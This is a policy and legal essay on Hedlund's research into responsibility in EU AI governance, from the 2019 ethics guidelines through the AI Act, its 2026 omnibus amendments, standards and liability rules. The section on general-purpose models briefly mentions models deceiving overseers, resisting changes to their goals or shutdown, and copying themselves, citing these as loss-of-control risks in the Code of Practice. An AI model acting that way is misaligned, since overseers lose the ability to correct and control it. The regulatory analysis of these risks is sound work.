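The public consultation drew over 500 comments before it closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, wanted AGI removed. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called the risks of AGI closer to science fiction than to science. If the group kept them, the think tank wanted it to add a section on the long-term benefits of advances that nobody could yet foresee. Avin and Belfield, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, also wrote to the group, in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The final wording went some way towards what the Center for Data Innovation wanted,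 though that does not prove that its letter had any effect.

Häggström provides the nearest thing to an inside account. He commented on the draft in January 2019 and on the final guidelines the day after their release. In the later post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019), he reports that he and Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, prepared some text together towards the end of the work but did not succeed in changing the final version. He endorses Metzinger's judgment that the normative substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed" and shares his suspicion of ethics washing by industry.

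This testimony blames companies more than politicians, which is not quite Hedlund's conclusion. It is also weak evidence, because Häggström does not say what the rejected text was about or who rejected it. He presumably knew about the group's discussions mainly through Metzinger, so their accounts are hardly independent. Metzinger's charge that the guidelines ignore the long term, in the commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts, is also too strong, since page 35 still mentions it. The most likely explanation is that the experts disagreed and settled on weak wording, and that the Commission, which had shown no interest in the subject, then dropped it. How hard companies pushed is unknown.

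### Competition as a condition

Hedlund suspects that the member states' dislike of dystopian subjects reflected their concern with growth and competition. She finds this concern throughout the process, usually as a condition that safety and ethics should have the highest priority only if they don't hamper innovation. In 2017 the Commission wrote that no measure should "stifle innovation", and in 2021 it wanted an "innovation-friendly" legal framework. The expert group gave a similar assurance about its guidelines in the draft.

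A 2016 text from the European Parliament said that Europe could become the global leader in AI. A few months later, the Commission wrote of staying in the lead. In *Robotics will be a key driver of economic growth*, Viola (2017), the Commission's head of digital policy, described Europe as a world leader that needed investment to keep its position. By 2020, researchers at Stanford had placed the United States and China clearly ahead, and the chair of the Parliament's new special committee on AI said that Europe could catch up if it woke up soon enough. Politicians and officials concluded that Europe must compete harder both when they thought it was ahead and when they thought it was behind. This is good evidence for Hedlund's claim that they took competition for granted.

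Ethics then became a way to compete. In 2018 the EU's permanent ethics advisers had worried about "ethics shopping", in which developers move to wherever the standards are lowest. The expert group answered with "responsible competitiveness", the idea that ethical AI would win users' trust, which would speed up adoption, and would give Europe a distinctive brand. Hedlund contrasts this with the EU's dispute over biological patents in the 1980s and 1990s, when ethics entered the discussion to reassure the public after strong opposition to a one-sided focus on growth. Metzinger took a harsher view, writing in a commentary excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that talk of trustworthy AI is really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

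The strategy's weakest assumption is that trust will increase sales. The Center for Data Innovation, which was arguing for lighter rules, called this "wishful thinking". It cited studies in which consumers in the EU and the United States trusted digital technologies about equally, although American privacy rules were less strict, and it expected people to choose products based on quality and cost. Equal trust does not show that a scandal would leave sales unharmed. But the objection shows why it is risky to defend ethics as good business. Anyone who accepted ethical duties to gain a competitive advantage has a reason to drop them if that advantage does not appear.

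### What the duties cost

Ethics and competitiveness can conflict within a single company. Identifying and managing risks takes staff and money, which may weaken the company's market position, and pressure to contribute to Europe's competitiveness may leave fewer resources for ethics. Hedlund also cites a conflict between ethical aims, since a larger dataset may reduce bias but intrude further on privacy. She treats stakeholders' warning to the Commission against "conflicting obligations" as a sign that the Commission recognised such value conflicts, but the phrase could just as well refer to overlapping laws.

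According to Hedlund, the Commission does not explicitly say how to resolve the conflict between safety and competition. It refers to "responsible innovation", which may reconcile them in the same way as responsible competitiveness. For example, a firm that tests a medical product thoroughly could recover the expense by selling it to hospitals that demand proof of testing. This approach fails where customers cannot see how much care a firm took, or where the people at risk are not the customers. An employer who buys a recruitment program may be content with it even if it harms rejected applicants.

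Hedlund takes up another difficulty, which the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand pointed out in 2018. Engineers who expect blame for a product's failure may become less willing to learn about its harmful effects, because knowledge makes them easier to blame. Backward-looking responsibility would then discourage forward-looking responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand propose some kind of insurance for the risks of innovation. An engineer who finds a defect could then investigate it without fearing ruin, and society would learn about it sooner.

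The Parliament's compulsory insurance of 2017 had a different purpose, which was to pay victims. Insurance for innovators carries the risk that they will take less care to avoid accidents whose costs they do not bear. An insurer could counter this by requiring tests or charging careless firms more. Hedlund treats the proposal as a sign that competition can help responsibility as well as hinder it, because it lowers the cost of acting responsibly. Insurance would not help in the worst case with AGI, because there might be no one left to compensate.

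### Above ethics or beside it?

Hedlund concludes that competition is the primary value and that ethics and responsibility can be seen as means to it. She argues that the process started from how AI could be advantageous, and that nobody asked what kind of society people want and whether AI could help create it.

Hedlund's quotations show that EU bodies constantly paired competitiveness and ethics, but not whether they ranked one above the other. The expert group wrote in its draft that AI is "not an end in itself" but a means to individual and societal well-being. It also wrote that Europe can spread its ethical approach only if it is competitive, which makes competitiveness a means to ethics. A reader could dismiss these sentences as rhetoric, but the same objection applies to the sentences about leadership.

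The Commission's decisions when competition conflicted with other aims are better evidence of its priorities. It proposed to ban social scoring by governments, even though suppliers might have profited from it, and to require costly checks on high-risk systems before and after sale. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, protected settings for trying out innovations, partly to soften the effect of its rules. Concern for competition limited how heavy the duties could be, but it did not always prevail. The evidence therefore supports Hedlund's weaker claim, that competition is a norm framing how the EU approached responsibility, much better than her claim that competition came first.

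Bodies with no product to sell also commonly appealed to competitiveness. On 24 June 2021 Lund University answered the Swedish government's request for comments on the proposal. The lecturer Johan Axhamn drafted the answer, *Yttrande över Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning* (Axhamn, 2021), and Hedlund was one of several members of the university's AI network who took part. The vice-chancellor issued it in the university's name, so it cannot show what Hedlund thought. The university supports the risk-based approach and suggests considering a wider set of prohibitions. It argues that common rules may strengthen the EU's international competitiveness, warns against putting European developers at a disadvantage, and welcomes the sandboxes because the other rules might otherwise discourage investment.

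The university asked for clearer requirements on traceability, so that people could find out afterwards where an error arose and hold someone accountable. It doubted that training data could ever be complete and free of errors, as the Commission demanded. Axhamn and colleagues feared that the demand might encourage developers to keep collecting sensitive data to make their datasets more representative. Hedlund describes a similar conflict between bias and privacy. Axhamn and colleagues also wanted the final law to be future-proof and flexible, but they did not mention AGI.

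## The AI Act as adopted and Hedlund's later studies, 2022 to 2026

Hedlund's article stops at the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so the comparison below with the adopted law is not hers. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, published the AI Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 in July 2024. Two years later they amended it through the "digital omnibus" on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the date when each part of the Act starts to apply. By the beginning of December 2026, companies had to obey the bans and the rules for general-purpose models, but the duties for high-risk systems were at least a year away.

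### Who has to do what

The adopted Act keeps the proposal's division between provider and deployer but gives the deployer more duties. Besides following the provider's instructions, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and stop using it if it proves dangerous. The deployer must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

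Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains this division by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Benefit is also one of Hedlund's principles, and capability is close to what she calls position. Control resembles her condition of efficacy, because it concerns what an agent can still change. For example, a model's developer controls the training data, while a hospital controls whether a doctor checks the result. Foreseeability isn't among the three principles in her EU article, though she uses it in later work. Teichmann's principles fit the Act well, but that doesn't prove that lawmakers reasoned from them. Lawmakers could have arrived at much the same division by copying product safety law, which puts most duties on the manufacturer.

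The largest addition for deployers is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it and where people can complain. They then notify the supervisory authority. This departs from the pattern Hedlund found, because ethics by design leaves such questions to designers, who may never see the welfare office where someone uses their product. But deployers do not have to consult the people affected. Since the omnibus, they may reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, must give them a questionnaire. These changes save work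 but also make it easier to treat the assessment as a formality.

Lawmakers also addressed a weakness in the proposal, which could have left a small provider dependent on a supplier that refused to share information. Under Article 25, the provider and its supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must cooperate. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus, the original provider must supply documentation, information about known failure modes and, where relevant, access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Large suppliers have good reason to include that restriction in their standard terms, which would leave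 a small firm that changes the system anyway without this help.

The drafting of standards best supports Hedlund's finding about technical experts. Many of the Act's duties are broad. For example, a provider must examine its training data for biases that may lead to discrimination, but the Act contains no method for measuring them. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are to supply such methods, and many of the specialists who draft them come from companies. Once the EU has published the references to these standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Unelected specialists on little-known committees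 are therefore settling some of the value questions that Hedlund wanted the public to discuss.

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs as high-risk. In the recruitment example, the seller must therefore check the data for bias if it markets the program under its own name, even though another firm chose the data. The employer must oversee the rankings and tell applicants about the program, but only a public employer, or a private one that provides public services, has to assess the effect on fundamental rights. How the seller should measure the gap between women and men will depend largely on standards that are not yet finished.

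### General-purpose models and loss of control

Hedlund was right that AGI had vanished from the proposal. The adopted Act doesn't use the term either, but it covers much of the subject. The Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days.

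The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers that neglect them. In the preamble, lawmakers mention problems with controlling models and aligning them with human intent, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. These concerns resemble those in the footnote on self-improving AGI that the High-Level Expert Group published in 2018 and dropped a few months later.

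The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more explicit. Independent experts drafted it with input from about a thousand participants. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. A signatory first works out how its model could cause such a loss and tests it for the relevant abilities and tendencies. It then compares the results with risk levels it defined beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going further, and it reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

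This is close to what Hedlund means by forward-looking responsibility, because a named company must ensure that something does not happen and a public authority supervises it. She had wanted to combine regulation with developers' own sense of responsibility. The code depends on both, since each company decides for itself how much risk to accept.

The code is voluntary, however. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its duties under the Act. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal implementing act. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to standards, but only standards bring the presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Act has a larger gap for models that never reach the market. It generally exempts research and development before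 release, and it may not cover a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes. The 2021 proposal had the same weakness.

AGI also looks much less speculative than it did when Hedlund wrote, because by late 2026 some forecasters expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers within a few years.

### What the omnibus changed

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It moved the start date for systems that are high-risk because of their use from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This group includes AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

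The European Parliament and Council give mainly practical reasons. The standards were late, many member states had not set up their authorities in time, and complying without either would have cost companies more than expected. They also state that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That may be true once the rules apply, but they will not yet protect a woman whom a program ranks too low in early 2027.

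The delay has no fixed end for some systems. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives a seller of recruitment software a reason to launch early and then avoid a redesign, even one that would make the product fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design stays the same.

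Other changes lighten the duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may use simplified technical documentation. Machinery moves from the Act's main regime to its own safety law, and a narrower definition of "safety component" removes some AI systems from the high-risk class. But lawmakers also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

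The amendments also address the conflict between detecting bias and protecting privacy, which Hedlund had described in 2022. For example, to check whether its software for assessing permit applications disadvantages an ethnic minority, a city needs data on ethnic origin, which EU law protects strictly. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias. The new Article 4a also lets deployers and providers of other systems use it if synthetic or anonymised data will not suffice, but they must delete it afterwards. The article does not require them to look for bias.

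Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds these changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only gained time. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, made the opposite criticism, calling the Commission's plans a rollback of digital rights. Raposo has a point about the substance, because providers will still have to meet most of the original requirements. The timing matters more for Hedlund's argument. Concern about costs led lawmakers to postpone duties they had already adopted, but not to abolish them, and it did not stop lawmakers from banning a profitable kind of product. Competition again limited ethics, more strongly than in 2021, but it still did not override all other values.

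In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over damage caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but discrimination alone does not give anyone a claim under it. A job applicant who believes a program discriminated against them must therefore rely on ordinary equality law and may find it hard to prove what happened inside the program. The EU has thus gone further with forward-looking than with backward-looking responsibility. The Act's fines partly address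 Robert Goodin's worry about duties that nobody can enforce, though the money does not go to the victims.

### Experts, citizens and AI literacy

In 2018 the Commission put independent scholars and company representatives in the same expert group, but the Act separates them into a scientific panel and an advisory forum. The Commission selects the panel's members for their knowledge, and they must be independent of AI providers. They advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and can formally alert it if they suspect a systemic risk. The advisory forum is made up of interested parties from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats. The forum advises the Commission and the member states and meets at least twice a year.

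This arrangement largely addresses the complaint that industry had too much weight in the expert group. It does less to provide the public deliberation Hedlund called for, because the forum's members represent organisations and neither body makes binding decisions. Citizens can complain to an authority, and in some cases demand an explanation of a decision, but only once a system is in use.

Article 4, on AI literacy, might have helped people take part earlier. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the omnibus, they must only "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. Both versions cover only people who operate AI on a company's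 behalf, so an employer may have to train the recruiter who reads the rankings, but not the applicants.

### Hedlund and Persson on experts, individuals and influence

In an article published online in 2022, Hedlund and Erik Persson asked whether technical experts should have duties to guide AI, which is a separate question from who received such duties in the EU process. By experts they mean people with hands-on knowledge of the technology, such as computer scientists, designers and programmers. They base responsibility on capacity, the ability to affect an outcome, and on position, being in the right place to act, like a bystander who sees someone fall. The position principle in the EU article covers both. Influence is a necessary condition for responsibility, much like efficacy in the EU article.

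They also draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists must weigh the foreseeable consequences of being wrong before they make a claim. A scientist who advises on face masks in a pandemic, for example, should consider what happens if the advice is mistaken. Hedlund and Persson extend this duty to AI experts, and then to harm that occurs even when nothing has gone wrong. A recommender algorithm that keeps users on a platform by showing them what they already like works as intended, but it may also divide the public into groups that never meet an opposing view. Hedlund and Persson's main evidence for this effect is a mathematical model of how opinions form, so the example is more useful as an illustration of their argument than as proof of the harm.

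A programmer who knows of such a risk and imposes it without justification is reckless, and one who should have known is negligent. But outsiders can hardly judge what an expert could have foreseen, so any expert could escape responsibility by pleading ignorance. Hedlund and Persson reply that experts must make a reasonable effort to find out, even if their employer has not asked them to. Since a single programmer may see only a small part of a system, they tentatively assign this duty to AI experts as a profession, whose members together know far more than any one of them.

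This last step is the weakest, because the profession hardly meets Hedlund's own conditions for collective responsibility. Unlike nurses, who have licences and disciplinary boards, AI developers have no body that can decide for them all, and many work as freelancers. They look more like the loose networks she excludes. EU law takes the simpler approach of putting the duty on the company. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems pose to public debate. Since the omnibus, the Commission also has the power under the AI Act to supervise AI built into those platforms.

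Hedlund and Persson put most stress on experts' duty to inform. In their view, experts should explain how the technology works and point out possible side effects so that others can decide, but should not choose society's values themselves. Their favourable example is Twitter, which commissioned and published a study showing that its algorithm amplified political content, and more so for the right than for the left. They contrast it with Facebook, whose former employee Frances Haugen testified in 2021 that its leaders had misled the public about harm they knew of. The EU article does not include this duty to inform, which could strengthen democratic control and not only threaten it.

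In *The future of AI in our hands*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) examine what responsibility ordinary people have, such as whether consumers should avoid apps that sell their data to questionable businesses and whether citizens should protest when the police use biased software. They apply five principles from the debate on climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. The principles often lead to similar results, and ability matters under all of them, which at first sight puts most of the burden on governments and large companies. But ability can change. If fairness requires giving more responsibility to people who now lack the knowledge or money to act on it, others must help them acquire the means, and by that standard the literacy duty in the AI Act looks narrow.

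They also argue that whoever assigns a responsibility must grant the influence needed to fulfil it. For example, an association cannot make its board responsible for the finances while forbidding it to make decisions about money. In the EU article, this link between responsibility and influence is a reason to worry about experts. Here it is also an opportunity, because giving responsibility to underrepresented groups would give them a say. Sparing them the burden can be an excuse for leaving them out.

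In *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people involved in AI at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations about who should guide AI in a safe and democratic direction. The answers differed, but influence emerged as an important basis for distributing responsibility. Several respondents thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would involve. Qualitative interviews can show how people reason, but not how common a view is among AI experts. These interviews supplement Hedlund's EU article, which relied only on documents.

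The respondents' view could also be harmful. If influence is a ground for responsibility, and responsibility entitles its holder to influence, those who already shape AI will keep gaining reasons to shape it further. The 2021 article contains a way out, which is to increase the abilities of people who have little influence, but someone who already has influence would have to start that process.
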